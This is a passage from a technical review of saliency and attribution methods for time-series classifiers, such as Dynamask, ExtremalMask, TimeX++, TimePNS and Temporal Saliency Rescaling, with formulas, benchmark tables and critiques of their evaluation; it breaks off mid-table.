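In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) justify a similar penalty by arguing that meaningful features usually occupy contiguous segments. This is reasonable for a heartbeat but not for the Spike data, where the correct answer is a single cell. Crabbé and van der Schaar more cautiously call smoothness a prior belief or a user's preference. Under either justification, a contiguous highlight is not evidence that the model uses contiguous steps. Rerunning the method with $\lambda_c = 0$ would show how much of the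 highlight comes from the penalty.

### Dynamask's results and later reruns

In their simplest test, Crabbé and van der Schaar applied saliency methods to a formula instead of a trained model. The input was a grid of 50 features by 50 steps, and at certain steps the formula added up the squares of certain readings. When only five features mattered, Dynamask had a recall of 0.58, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients. Both had a precision of 0.99.

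The gap in recall between Dynamask and integrated gradients is misleading. Crabbé and van der Schaar rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 and average recall over all thresholds. The result equals the mean score of the cells that matter. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline scores each of those cells by its squared reading, so one large reading shrinks the other scores after rescaling. The formula uses 130 cells, and for 130 normally distributed readings the mean square is about 0.13 of the largest square. The recall of 0.14 for integrated gradients therefore reflects unequal contributions, not missed cells. Dynamask scores higher because its area penalty pushes the values towards 1.

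A harder test used a version of the State data in which the active feature counts as correct at every step. Dynamask had the highest AUPRC, 0.85, followed by integrated gradients with 0.79. Enguehard later ran similar tests in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) and added a new method, ExtremalMask. Liu and colleagues later did the same with their own method, ContraLSP. The table gives precision and recall, each averaged over thresholds.

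| Method | Crabbé and van der Schaar | Enguehard | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.36 / 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 / 0.78 | 0.92 / 0.45 | 0.93 / 0.34 |
| FIT | 0.44 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.55 | 0.45 / 0.59 |
| ExtremalMask | – | 0.89 / 0.78 | 0.87 / 0.77 |
| ContraLSP | – | – | 0.90 / 0.81 |

FIT's results barely change between laboratories, while Dynamask's precision falls from 0.88 to 0.36. Enguehard attributes some of the differences to faults in the original Dynamask code. Dynamask may also be sensitive to its settings, because the fraction $a$ limits how many cells it can highlight.

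The hospital results did not replicate well either. Crabbé and van der Schaar applied Dynamask to the MIMIC-III mortality model, using the deletion game without a smoothness penalty. They found that replacing the readings Dynamask chose changed the predictions more than replacing those chosen by other methods. In Enguehard's rerun, replacing the top 20% of readings with each patient's average gave a cross-entropy of 0.097 for Dynamask and 0.098 for integrated gradients, where a higher value means a larger change.

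### Learning the replacement values

Enguehard objects that local averages ignore patterns that repeat over long periods. Suppose a series has regular spikes followed by one larger spike. Blurring an ordinary spike leaves a gap in the rhythm, which may change the output and make that spike look important. Another ordinary spike would be a better replacement. ExtremalMask therefore trains a network $N$ to produce the replacements while it learns the mask:

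$$\min_{M, N}\ \lambda_1 \|M\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|N(X)\|_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(p(y|X),\ p(y|\Phi(X, M))\big), \qquad B = N(X)$$

Without the middle term, which penalises large replacement values, the objective has a useless solution in which $N$ copies the input and the mask hides everything. The prediction stays the same, but the saliency map is blank.

The middle term penalises copying a reading through the network, but not always more than keeping it through the mask is penalised. Enguehard sets both weights to 1, so the penalty is 1 for keeping a reading $x$ through the mask and $|x|$ for reproducing it through the network. In standardised data, copying therefore has the smaller penalty for every reading within one standard deviation of the mean. In the capped example, the reading at step 4 is exactly 1, so both penalties are 1.

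A real network may not reach the solution with the lowest loss, but one of Enguehard's experiments suggests that information does leak this way. On the State data, lowering $\lambda_2$ from 1 to 0.1 reduced recall from 0.75 to 0.08, although precision rose from 0.89 to 0.95. Recall here is the mean mask value of the correct cells, so the mask was close to zero where it should have been high. The replacements presumably carried the information instead.

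On the hospital data, most of ExtremalMask's gain over Dynamask did not come from learning the replacements. When zeros replaced the 20% of readings that each method ranked most important, the cross-entropy was 0.318 for ExtremalMask, 0.127 for integrated gradients and 0.106 for Dynamask. A version of ExtremalMask that always used zeros as replacements reached 0.305. Enguehard suggests that many measurements hardly vary during a stay, so a patient's own average reveals nearly as much as the original readings, while zero, the average over all patients, removes more information.

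ExtremalMask gave later hours more weight on average. Enguehard checked this by hiding whole stretches of the stay. Hiding early hours had little effect, but hiding the last 12 hours turned every positive prediction negative.

The deletion game worked less well. Its goal is to change the output as much as possible, which gives no obvious target for training a network, so Enguehard used the model's prediction for a series of zeros as the target. Precision on State fell from 0.885 to 0.346, while recall rose from 0.781 to 0.863. Neither game shows whether a reading raised or lowered the output.

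### ContraLSP

Liu and colleagues argue that zeros and averages distort the shape of a series, while blurred and learned replacements often stay close to the original and so reveal its class. Their method, ContraLSP, tries to make the replacements resemble other kinds of series. It divides the replacement series into two clusters and moves each one towards the opposite cluster. If $D_{\text{own}}$ and $D_{\text{other}}$ are its average distances from selected members of the two clusters, the loss for a replacement series $X^r$ is

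$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cntr}} = \max(0,\ D_{\text{other}} - D_{\text{own}} - b) + \|X^r\|_1$$

Liu and colleagues want the distance to the other cluster to be smaller by a margin $b$, which they set to 1. The printed formula is weaker, because its first term is zero until that distance is larger by more than 1. This may be a misprint. The method also doesn't use class labels, so the other cluster may not match the opposite class. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the replacements may not be different enough.

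The mask has one gate for each cell. During training, ContraLSP adds random noise to each gate's parameter and clips the result to between 0 and 1. It penalises the expected number of open gates instead of the sum of their values, which favours masks close to 0 or 1. A second network smooths the gates according to the trend in the series.

In an ablation on the State data, removing the contrastive loss lowered precision from 0.90 to 0.88, while removing the trend network lowered it to 0.77. The smoother therefore contributes much more to precision than the new replacements do. The State data also suit a smoother because the same feature stays active for many consecutive steps. On the mortality data, when zeros replaced the top 20% of readings, cross-entropy was 0.357 with ContraLSP, up from 0.318 with ExtremalMask.

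### TimeX

Fitting a new mask to every patient is slow. *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency* (Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) introduces TimeX, which instead trains one network to produce a mask for any series in a single pass. TimeX gives each cell a probability $\pi_{d,t}$ of staying visible and draws a mask of ones and zeros from these probabilities.

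TimeX never feeds the masked series to the original classifier, because they would be off-distribution inputs. It makes a copy of the classifier and trains the copy on masked series. Let $z_i$ be the original network's internal vector for series $i$, and $z_i^E$ the copy's vector for the masked version. The main loss compares how similar each pair of series looks to the two networks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MBC}} = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \big(D(z_i, z_j) - D(z_i^E, z_j^E)\big)^2$$

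Here $D$ is cosine similarity and $n$ is the number of series in the batch. If the original network represents two patients similarly, the copy should represent their masked records similarly. Another loss does the same for the predicted class probabilities. As printed, both losses compare only pairs of patients, so a copy that swapped "dies" and "survives" for every patient would still get a perfect score. Such a swap is unlikely because the copy starts from the original weights.

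TimeX adds a smoothness penalty like Dynamask's and another that pulls each probability towards a chosen value $r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_m = \sum_{d,t} \Big[\pi_{d,t} \ln \frac{\pi_{d,t}}{r} + (1 - \pi_{d,t}) \ln \frac{1 - \pi_{d,t}}{1 - r}\Big]$$

Queen and colleagues use $r = 0.5$. This penalty draws a cell that makes no difference towards 0.5 instead of 0, so it does not hide as much as possible.

The masks are restricted to ones and zeros because partial masking can preserve a pattern while ranking the cells wrongly. Suppose a model looks for the highest reading, and the series contains a 10 and a 3. Mask values of 0.5 and 0.9 turn these into 5 and 2.7. The first reading is still the highest, so the prediction stays the same, but the mask ranks the second as more important. On heart recordings, where the correct answer is the part of the heartbeat that reveals an arrhythmia, allowing partial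 masks reduced AUPRC from 0.472 to 0.401. That answer marks the informative part of the data, but the classifier may use other parts too.

The weak point of TimeX is that its masks explain the copy, not the original classifier. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue in *TimeX++* (2024) that two models can behave alike while relying on different inputs. Training the mask and the copy together also allows the choice of visible cells to become a code for the class. For example, the mask could show hour 1 for patients who will die and hour 2 for those who will survive, and the copy could then predict correctly while ignoring the readings. *Hide&amp;Seek* (2026) credits Jethani and colleagues (2021) with first identifying this problem.

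### TimeX++

TimeX++ starts from the information bottleneck principle. A good explanation $X'$ should reveal as much as possible about the label $Y$ and as little as possible about the full series $X$:

$$\max\ I(Y; X') - \alpha\, I(X; X')$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Taken literally, this objective also rewards encoding the class directly, for example as very large values for one class and small values for the other. Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore replace the first term with a test on the original classifier, which could not have learned such a code. They replace the second term with the penalty $\mathcal{L}_m$ and add a smoothness term.

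To avoid off-distribution inputs, TimeX++ first fills the hidden cells with random values that have the right mean and variance. A further network then turns the result into a more realistic series $\tilde X$. With $f$ as the original classifier, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LC}}\big(f(X), f(\tilde X)\big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_M + \beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dr}})$$

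$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LC}}$ penalises a changed prediction, and $\mathcal{L}_M$ combines the two mask penalties. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ keeps the generated series close to the real distribution, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dr}}$ keeps each generated series close to its randomly filled version.

The table shows the AUPRC that Zheng and colleagues reported for a 2026 version of TimeX++ on four artificial data sets and the heart recordings.

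| Method | FreqShapes | SeqComb-UV | SeqComb-MV | LowVar | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.752 | 0.576 | 0.330 | 0.869 | 0.418 |
| Dynamask | 0.220 | 0.442 | 0.314 | 0.139 | 0.328 |
| WinIT | 0.507 | 0.457 | 0.281 | 0.167 | 0.305 |
| TimeX | 0.832 | 0.712 | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.472 |
| TimeX++ | 0.891 | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.947 | 0.660 |

TimeX++ performs best on all five data sets, but integrated gradients beats Dynamask on all five and matches TimeX on LowVar. Jang and colleagues, using their own removal score, also found that plain integrated gradients beat several learned-mask methods.

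Generating realistic series reintroduces the leak that Enguehard had to penalise. In the 2026 version, the generating network receives the complete input as well as the mask, so it can restore hidden readings, and only the distance penalty discourages this. A useful check would be to generate the series from the visible cells alone and see whether the prediction stays the same.

### Attribution and counterfactuals together

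Zheng and colleagues extend the same objective to counterfactuals, altered series that the classifier assigns to a different class. A counterfactual search with no restrictions can change the prediction with tiny, meaningless adjustments across the whole series. Their version learns a grid of changes $E$ and applies it only inside the mask:

$$\tilde X = X + M \odot E$$

On the heart recordings, the new method changed 8.4% of the cells and reached the target class 84.8% of the time. A competing method, CONFETTI, reached the target class 97.7% of the time but changed 28.7% of the cells. The new method's changes were larger, with an average squared-distance score of 0.767 compared with 0.200 for CONFETTI.

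Zheng and colleagues describe the counterfactual as causal verification of the attribution. That claim is too strong, because changing a cell can change the prediction even if the cell contributed nothing to it. In the four-step example, changing step 2 from 0 to −8 lowers $h_4$ from 2 to 0, although step 2 contributed nothing to the original score. The method also trains separately for attributions, with $r = 0.5$, and counterfactuals, with $r = 0.1$, so the counterfactual may use a different mask from the one it is supposed to verify.

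### Sufficient but not necessary

Most of these methods look for cells that are enough to preserve a prediction. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sufficiency*, argue that an explanation should also show which cells the prediction needs. Let $\hat y$ be the original predicted class, $\hat y_M$ the class when only the cells in $M$ keep their readings, and $\hat y_{\bar M}$ the class when those cells take replacements and all others keep their readings. The probabilities of sufficiency and necessity are

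$$\text{PS}(M) = P(\hat y_M = \hat y \mid \hat y_{\bar M} \neq \hat y), \qquad \text{PN}(M) = P(\hat y_{\bar M} \neq \hat y \mid \hat y_M = \hat y)$$

The randomness comes from the replacement values. Suppose the capped example predicts the positive class when its score is at least 0.75, and all replacements are zero.

| Steps | Score if only these remain | Score without these | Sufficient? | Necessary? |
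|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | no | no |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | yes |

Step 4 alone is sufficient but not necessary, because steps 1 and 3 can replace it. In general, a set of steps is necessary exactly when the rest of the series is not sufficient. Under the formal definition, however, PS for step 4 is undefined, because removing step 4 never changes the class and so the condition never holds.

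No single step is necessary here, so ranking steps by their individual necessity would produce a blank map, as single-step occlusion does. Necessity therefore complements sufficiency but cannot replace it.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a recording of a heart attack, in which one part rises while another usually falls. In their example, either part alone is enough to preserve the diagnosis, but the model relies mainly on the rise, so only removing the rise changes the diagnosis. This is possible only if the rest of the recording counts against the diagnosis. Otherwise, the fall would still be enough to preserve it after the rise was removed.

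TimePNS first trains a mask for sufficiency, much as TimeX++ does. It also learns a model of hidden factors that generate the series and influence one another over time. It then changes one factor at one time step, computes the effect on later factors, converts the result back into a series and measures how far the probability of the predicted class drops. These drops guide a second round of mask training. Passing changes forward in time could help with repeated laboratory results, because a change to the original measurement can also alter its later copies.

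The necessity score compares the prediction for the real series with the prediction for a reconstructed one. If the reconstruction is imperfect, the probability may fall even when the changed factor is irrelevant. Comparing two reconstructions, with and without the change, would remove this error.

TimePNS had AUPRCs of 0.857 on FreqShapes, 0.746 on SeqComb-MV and 0.919 on LowVar. Ma and colleagues report lower AUPRCs for TimeX++ (0.829, 0.666 and 0.896), but Zheng and colleagues report AUPRCs for their version of TimeX++ that are higher than TimePNS's on all three datasets. The planted-signal results therefore don't show which method is better.

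The removal tests measure necessity more directly. Ma and colleagues took the top 25% of cells from each method and replaced only those that the other method had not chosen. Replacing the cells unique to TimePNS usually changed the prediction more than replacing those unique to TimeX or TimeX++. In one epilepsy recording, keeping only the top half of the cells from any of the three methods preserved the prediction. Removing TimeX's half lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001, compared with 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. The other half of the recording was evidently sufficient too, so TimeX had found one of at least two sufficient sets of cells, and its map did not show that another existed.

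## Confusing important times with important features

A saliency map of hospital data has to identify both the hour and the measurement that mattered. In their 2020 benchmark, Ismail and colleagues found that many maps highlight the correct time steps but mark nearly every feature at those steps. The four-step example can't show this error because it has only one feature.

### Seventy artificial data sets

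Ismail and colleagues filled the benchmark's 50-by-50 grids by sampling every feature independently from one of seven processes: Gaussian noise, a noisy sine wave, a noisy wave with varying amplitude and frequency, two kinds of autoregressive series (in which each value depends on the one before), a nonlinear autoregressive series and a Gaussian process. In most layouts, the planted block is 1 higher for one class and 1 lower for the other, but in the positional layouts the class depends on where the block is. Some layouts also have a "moving" version, in which the block changes position between samples. Ten layouts and seven processes give 70 data sets.

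The table uses the block sizes from the group's 2021 follow-up. The last column is the precision of a map that highlights all 50 features at exactly the right steps.

| Layout | Informative steps | Informative features | Share of grid | Precision of whole columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Box | 30 | 30 | 36% | 60% |
| Small Middle Box | 15 | 15 | 9% | 30% |
| Rare Time | 6 | 40 | 9.6% | 80% |
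| Rare Features | 40 | 6 | 9.6% | 12% |
| Positional | 20 | 20 | 16% | 40% |

Highlighting whole columns would look almost right in Rare Time. In Rare Features, 88% of the highlighted cells would be noise.

Ismail and colleagues trained a plain LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer, and reported results only for models with over 95% accuracy. A model can pass that threshold using very little of the block, because with Gaussian noise the average of any three of the 900 cells in Middle Box is enough for 96% accuracy.

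They applied ten saliency methods. Six use gradients or DeepLIFT: the raw gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP and DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over many baselines. The other four are occlusion, ablation, permutation and sampled Shapley values. As a control, they shuffled the scores of a randomly chosen method.

### Weighted precision and recall

Saliency scores fall off roughly exponentially with rank, so two cells with neighbouring ranks can have very different scores. Ismail and colleagues therefore weight each cell by its score. Let $P$ be the planted cells and $H$ the highest-scoring cells that together hold a share $q$ of all the saliency. Then

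$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{H \cap P} R_{d,t}}{\sum_{H} R_{d,t}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{H \cap P} R_{d,t}}{\sum_{P} R_{d,t}}$$

Suppose two planted cells score 0.5 and 0.15, and two empty cells score 0.3 and 0.05. The top two cells hold 80% of the saliency. Weighted precision is 0.5/0.8, or 0.63, and weighted recall is 0.5/0.65, or 0.77. Counting cells would give 0.5 for both.

Ismail and colleagues raised $q$ from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points and calculated the area under each curve. At each level they also measured the model's accuracy after replacing the cells in $H$ with new draws from the noise process, which kept the altered series close to the training data.

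The recall curve is hard to interpret under these definitions. If all the saliency lies on planted cells, recall at each level equals $q$, so the area under the curve is about 0.5, the same as for random scores. The weighted AUPRC distinguishes these two cases, because only the first map gets 1. But a map with all its saliency on one planted cell also gets 1, because planted cells with a score of zero don't lower weighted recall.

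### Right steps, wrong features

Ismail and colleagues also scored steps and features separately, counting a step or feature as informative if it contained any planted cell. AUPRC was higher for steps than for features. Recall for features was very high and precision very low, as one would expect if the maps highlighted whole columns. The layouts are balanced between steps and features, so the difference in AUPRC does not arise simply because more steps than features were informative.

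The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of saliency method, and the 2020 results showed no clear differences between methods. The figures in Ismail and colleagues' 2021 follow-up support the first finding but only partly support the second. The table gives weighted precision minus that of random scores, averaged over ten data sets, for networks with ordinary training, all of which had at least 99% accuracy.

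| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.110 | −0.083 | −0.097 | −0.098 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.188 | 0.202 | 0.214 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.233 | 0.248 | 0.263 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | −0.018 | 0.061 | −0.040 | −0.014 |

With integrated gradients, precision varies by 0.316 between networks. For the convolutional network, it varies by 0.175 between methods, which is still large enough to matter when choosing a method.

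The plain LSTM does worse than random scores with every method. On Middle Box, random scores should have a precision of about 0.36, and the LSTM's gradient map falls 0.280 below random, so its precision is at most about 0.08. Highlighting whole columns at the right steps would give 0.6, so these maps must have missed the right steps as well as the right features. The LSTM's bias towards late steps, which the same group described in 2019, would explain this, because the box ends before the series does.

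Masking gave a similar result for the LSTM, where replacing the highest-scored cells lowered accuracy about as quickly as replacing random ones. For the convolutional network, accuracy fell fastest with the gradient and SmoothGrad, but the methods with the steepest falls usually had the lowest precision and recall. This may be because each masking level removes a fixed share of the saliency instead of a fixed number of cells. A map with nearly equal scores loses far more cells at the 10% level than a map with a few high peaks, so accuracy can fall faster even if the map ranks the cells less accurately.

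### The same data as an image

To investigate the cause, Ismail and colleagues gave the same grids to an ordinary convolutional network for image classification. Its gradients were highest on cells where both the time step and the feature were informative, while the temporal convolutional network's gradients spread along the feature axis.

Ismail and colleagues also reshaped pictures of handwritten digits into time series. The temporal network received each picture as 784 steps of one feature, 392 steps of two features or 28 steps of 28 features. The saliency maps were readable with one feature and harder to read with two or 28. They conclude that saliency maps fail when the input combines the time and feature domains, but they do not identify the mathematical mechanism. They also warn against treating time series as images as a general practice, because this can reduce accuracy.

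The comparison shows that the planted signal is not too hard to locate. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the image and temporal networks have different connections and learned weights. The image network may also benefit from the planted block's features being adjacent, whereas the order of features such as heart rate and lactate in a hospital table is arbitrary. The single-feature result is even weaker evidence, because with one feature per step, a method cannot choose the wrong feature at the right step.

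A NeurIPS reviewer of Ismail and colleagues' paper objected that most of the data were images with one axis relabeled as time, and that the conclusion might reflect the data more than the methods. The published benchmark includes several genuine time-series processes, but the features are still independent of each other, unlike the features in patient data.

A likely contributor is the mixing of features in the convolutional network's first layer. If filter $k$ covers one step and computes $u_k(t) = \sum_d w_{k,d}\, x_{d,t}$, the gradient is

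$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{d,t}} = \sum_k w_{k,d}\, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial u_k(t)}$$

Only the weights $w_{k,d}$ distinguish one feature from another, and they are the same at every step. When the score is sensitive to the filters at step $t$, every feature with substantial weights can get a high gradient there, including features that carry only noise. Ordinary training may not reduce the weights on noise features to zero once the model classifies well.

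If this is what happens, the map correctly shows the model's sensitivity, since changing the noise feature would change the score, and is wrong only as a guide to where the data carry information. The 2021 results give this explanation some support. The training procedure that reduced the LSTM's time bias also raised the convolutional network's precision above random from 0.106 to 0.168 with the same raw gradient, so some of the blur came from the network's weights. Giving each feature its own filters also keeps the features separate, but this lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points in the *dCAM* comparison, and such filters cannot learn patterns that involve several features.

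### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

Ismail and colleagues propose a correction, Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR), which works on top of any saliency method $R$. It scores a reading by how much the saliency map changes when the reading becomes zero:

1. Compute the ordinary map $R(X)$.
2. For each step $t$, set all features at that step to zero, compute a new map and add up the absolute changes over the whole grid. This gives the time score $\Delta_t$.
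3. Compare $\Delta_t$ with a threshold $\alpha$. If it is not above the threshold, give every feature at that step a score of zero.
4. At each remaining step, set one feature at a time to zero and add up the changes in the map in the same way. This gives the feature score $\Delta_{d,t}$.
5. Multiply the two scores:

$$R^{\text{TSR}}_{d,t} = \Delta_t \times \Delta_{d,t}$$

With no threshold, a 50-by-50 grid needs 50 extra maps for the time scores and 2,500 for the feature scores. Skipping 55% of the time steps reduces the total to 1,175. The paper's formula for computational complexity uses $\alpha$ as the fraction of steps skipped, but the algorithm compares $\alpha$ directly with a saliency score. Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper gives no guidance on choosing $\alpha$.

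TSR measures changes in the saliency map, which need not match changes in the output. In the four-step example, the raw gradients of the linear score are the same for every input, so setting a reading to zero leaves the map unchanged and TSR gives zero everywhere. With gradient times input, TSR squares the original attributions, turning (0.5, 0, 0.5, 1) into (0.25, 0, 0.25, 1). It therefore loses completeness, and because it adds up absolute changes, it also loses the sign of each attribution.

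Because SmoothGrad uses random noise, two of its maps of the same input differ slightly. TSR adds up these differences over 2,500 cells, which probably explains why TSR did not improve SmoothGrad.

### What a product can't represent

A faster version calculates one score per step and one per feature, masking each feature over the whole series. It needs only 100 extra maps for the 50-by-50 grid, but it cannot represent every pattern. For example, it cannot represent a linear model whose score comes from heart rate at hour 1 and lactate at hour 2.

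| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 1 | 0 |
| Lactate | 0 | 1 |

Both hours and both features have a score of 1, so all four products are 1. No other choice of scores would work, because a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, and setting any of these factors to zero would also give a score of zero to a cell that matters.

Masking individual cells, as in step 4, recovers this pattern. The printed algorithm is ambiguous because its text describes masking one feature at one time, while its formula masks the whole feature. However, the compute estimate is consistent with masking individual cells.

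Even then, the time score can distort the ranking. Suppose that at hour 1 heart rate contributes 4 and lactate contributes 1, and that at hour 2 only lactate contributes, with a value of 2. With gradient times input, the time scores are 5 and 2. Lactate then gets 1 × 5 = 5 at hour 1 and 2 × 2 = 4 at hour 2. Lactate's smaller contribution ranks higher because it shares an hour with heart rate's large one, which is a form of the confusion that TSR was meant to remove.

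### How large the gains were

Ismail and colleagues report these AUPRCs for the temporal convolutional network:

| Method | Middle Box | Moving Box |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with TSR | 0.399 | 0.335 |

TSR raised the gradient's AUPRC by about a fifth on Middle Box and by half on Moving Box. On each, its AUPRC was only about 0.05 higher than that of DeepSHAP, which needs far fewer calculations.

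These scores are modest. A random map should score about 0.36 on Middle Box, although the 2021 comparison suggests that the group's random control scored lower. A map that marked every feature at exactly the right time steps would score about 0.6. Even after rescaling, the maps scored below that, so they must have put a good deal of saliency on the wrong steps as well as the wrong features.

### Later comparisons

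*XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023) tested TSR on 120 artificial data sets built in the same way, half of them with a single feature. It added TSR to three gradient methods and to occlusion. The methods were slightly better at ranking the planted cells highest without TSR. TSR had mixed effects on the share of total saliency that fell on planted cells. With a single feature, it raised that share for the raw gradient but lowered it for Gradient SHAP. TSR also made the maps slightly more concentrated, but squaring the scores would do that even if their order stayed the same.

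*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2024) compared eleven methods on real data. TSR with integrated gradients came fourth on electricity forecasting, third on traffic forecasting and fifth on MIMIC-III mortality. The mortality scores are puzzling. Masking the cells TSR ranked highest had by far the largest effect of any method on the four networks tested, but so did masking all the other cells. Some of the reported drops in AUROC exceed 0.9, although the networks' AUROC was only about 0.8 before masking, so they can't be ordinary drops and are weak evidence for or against TSR.

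Like TSR, Islam and Fox's WinTSR multiplies a time score by a feature score, but it measures changes in the model's output instead of changes in a saliency map. This made it 32 to 367 times faster than TSR. It ranked first on all three data sets, with plain ablation second. WinTSR's feature score is an ablation score, so comparing WinTSR with plain ablation shows what the time score adds. With the time score, the effect of masking the top cells, averaged over five networks, rose from 11.0 to 12.6 on electricity and from 11.1 to 12.0 on traffic. On mortality, the only classification task, it stayed at 0.58.

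TSR is still used. For example, *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025) combines it with integrated gradients to explain a model of lung scans. *EXCODER* (2026) raises a different objection, that scoring individual time points may obscure dependencies within a subsequence.

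## Patterns and dependencies that span many time steps

Every method described so far gives each reading its own score. This suits a spike or a planted block, but a class can also depend on a rhythm, a trend or a shape, which exists only across several readings. Readings in a series are also correlated, so it can be unclear which of two neighbouring steps should score higher.

### A rhythm that no single hour carries

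Suppose a patient's temperature follows a smooth wave around its average for 48 hours. The wave repeats every 12 hours in one class of patients and every 24 hours in the other, and its starting point varies at random among patients. The temperature at any single hour has the same range of values in both classes, so one reading alone isn't enough to identify the class. Two readings 12 hours apart are equal in the first class, and in the second they are equally far from the average on opposite sides.

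A model could recognise the first class by measuring the strength of the 12-hour rhythm:

$$S(X) = \left(\frac{2}{T}\right)^2 \left[\Big(\sum_t x_t \cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{12}\Big)^2 + \Big(\sum_t x_t \sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{12}\Big)^2\right]$$

With $T = 48$, a 12-hour wave of height 1 scores 1 and a 24-hour wave scores 0. For the 12-hour wave, the gradient at each step is $4x_t/T$. It shrinks in proportion along the path to a zero baseline, so integrated gradients uses half of it on average and gives

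$$R_t = \frac{2}{T}\,x_t^2 = \frac{x_t^2}{24}$$

The map gives every peak and trough a score of about 0.042 and is blank where the wave crosses its average. If the wave starts three hours later, the brightest and blank hours swap, but the model's score is still 1.

A second model ignores rhythm and computes only the size of the swings, $\frac{2}{T}\sum_t x_t^2$. It gives both classes a score of 1. Its map for the 12-hour wave is $x_t^2/24$, the same as the first model's at every hour. Both maps satisfy completeness, but a reader can't tell from them which model uses the rhythm.

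In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) note that when the signal is a single wave, the distance between the highlighted peaks matters, not which peaks are highlighted. They consider it impossible for a person to work out the model's rule from the saliency map when several waves overlap.

### Testing maps on frequency, phase and amplitude

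Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, tested common methods on classes of this kind. They call a property such as frequency a latent feature because it belongs to the series as a whole. They simulated ten classification tasks with a single measured variable. In four, the class depended on a shapelet, a short distinctive subsequence, which here covered a fifth of the series and appeared at the start, in the middle, at the end or in a random position. In the other six, the class depended on the frequency, phase (starting point) or amplitude (height) of the main wave, with either one wave or ten in the series.

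*What about the Latent Space?* applied integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP to six classifiers, and also examined the weights of input-cell attention. The table gives the accuracy it reported for each classifier. "Guided" refers to the training procedure that Ismail and colleagues designed to improve gradient maps.

| Classifier | Shapelet | Frequency | Phase | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
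| LSTM | 85% | 97% | 52% | 100% |
| LSTM, guided | 82% | 91% | 54% | 92% |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 93% | 94% | 95% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | 62% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Convolutional network, guided | 87% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Temporal convolutional network | 74% | 96% | 98% | 100% |

The saliency methods systematically failed to produce relevant maps when the class depended on a latent feature. Most of the classifiers had learned the latent tasks well, so poor classifiers cannot explain this failure. However, the two ordinary LSTMs were close to guessing on the phase task, so their maps for that task are not evidence against the methods.

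An unreadable map can still be faithful. In the temperature example, integrated gradients divides the score correctly among the hours, but hours are the wrong units. This fits Schröder and colleagues' conclusion that integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and input-cell attention are worth refining to score latent features.

When a saliency map is unreadable, they suggest comparing the series with a similar one from the opposite class. In their amplitude and phase experiments, these comparisons correctly revealed how the peaks differed. They also suggest that anyone who already suspects a particular property compute it first and train the classifier on it. This makes the scores readable but, like input-cell attention, changes the model.

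### Carrying attributions into the frequency domain

The Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves, each with its own frequency, height and starting point. The transform loses no information, so a model of the readings can also be treated as a model of the waves. Cross-domain Integrated Gradients, from *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025), places the inverse transform in front of the trained classifier and applies integrated gradients to the waves instead of the readings.

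The transform describes wave $k$ by a complex number $z_k = p_k + i q_k$, whose two parts together fix its height and starting point. The attribution of the wave adds the contributions of both parts, with $p'_k$ and $q'_k$ as the baseline's values:

$$R_k = \int_0^1 \left[(p_k - p'_k)\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial p_k} + (q_k - q'_k)\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial q_k}\right] d\alpha$$

As before, $\alpha$ moves along a straight line from baseline to input, and completeness still holds. The method also works with other transforms if they are invertible and differentiable.

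Because the Fourier transform is linear, a straight line between two sets of waves is also a straight line between the two series. Integrated gradients over waves therefore evaluates the same altered series as ordinary integrated gradients and only regroups the result, so any fault in the baseline or the path affects both methods. Let $x_t$ be the value of the series at step $t$, $c_k(t)$ the value of wave $k$ at that step, and $\bar g_t$ the average gradient along the path. With a zero baseline, the score of a time step is $x_t\,\bar g_t$ and the score of a wave is $\sum_t c_k(t)\,\bar g_t$.

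For the linear score in the four-step example, the gradients are (0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1) and the input (4, 0, 1, 1) splits into three components.

| Component | Values at steps 1 to 4 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
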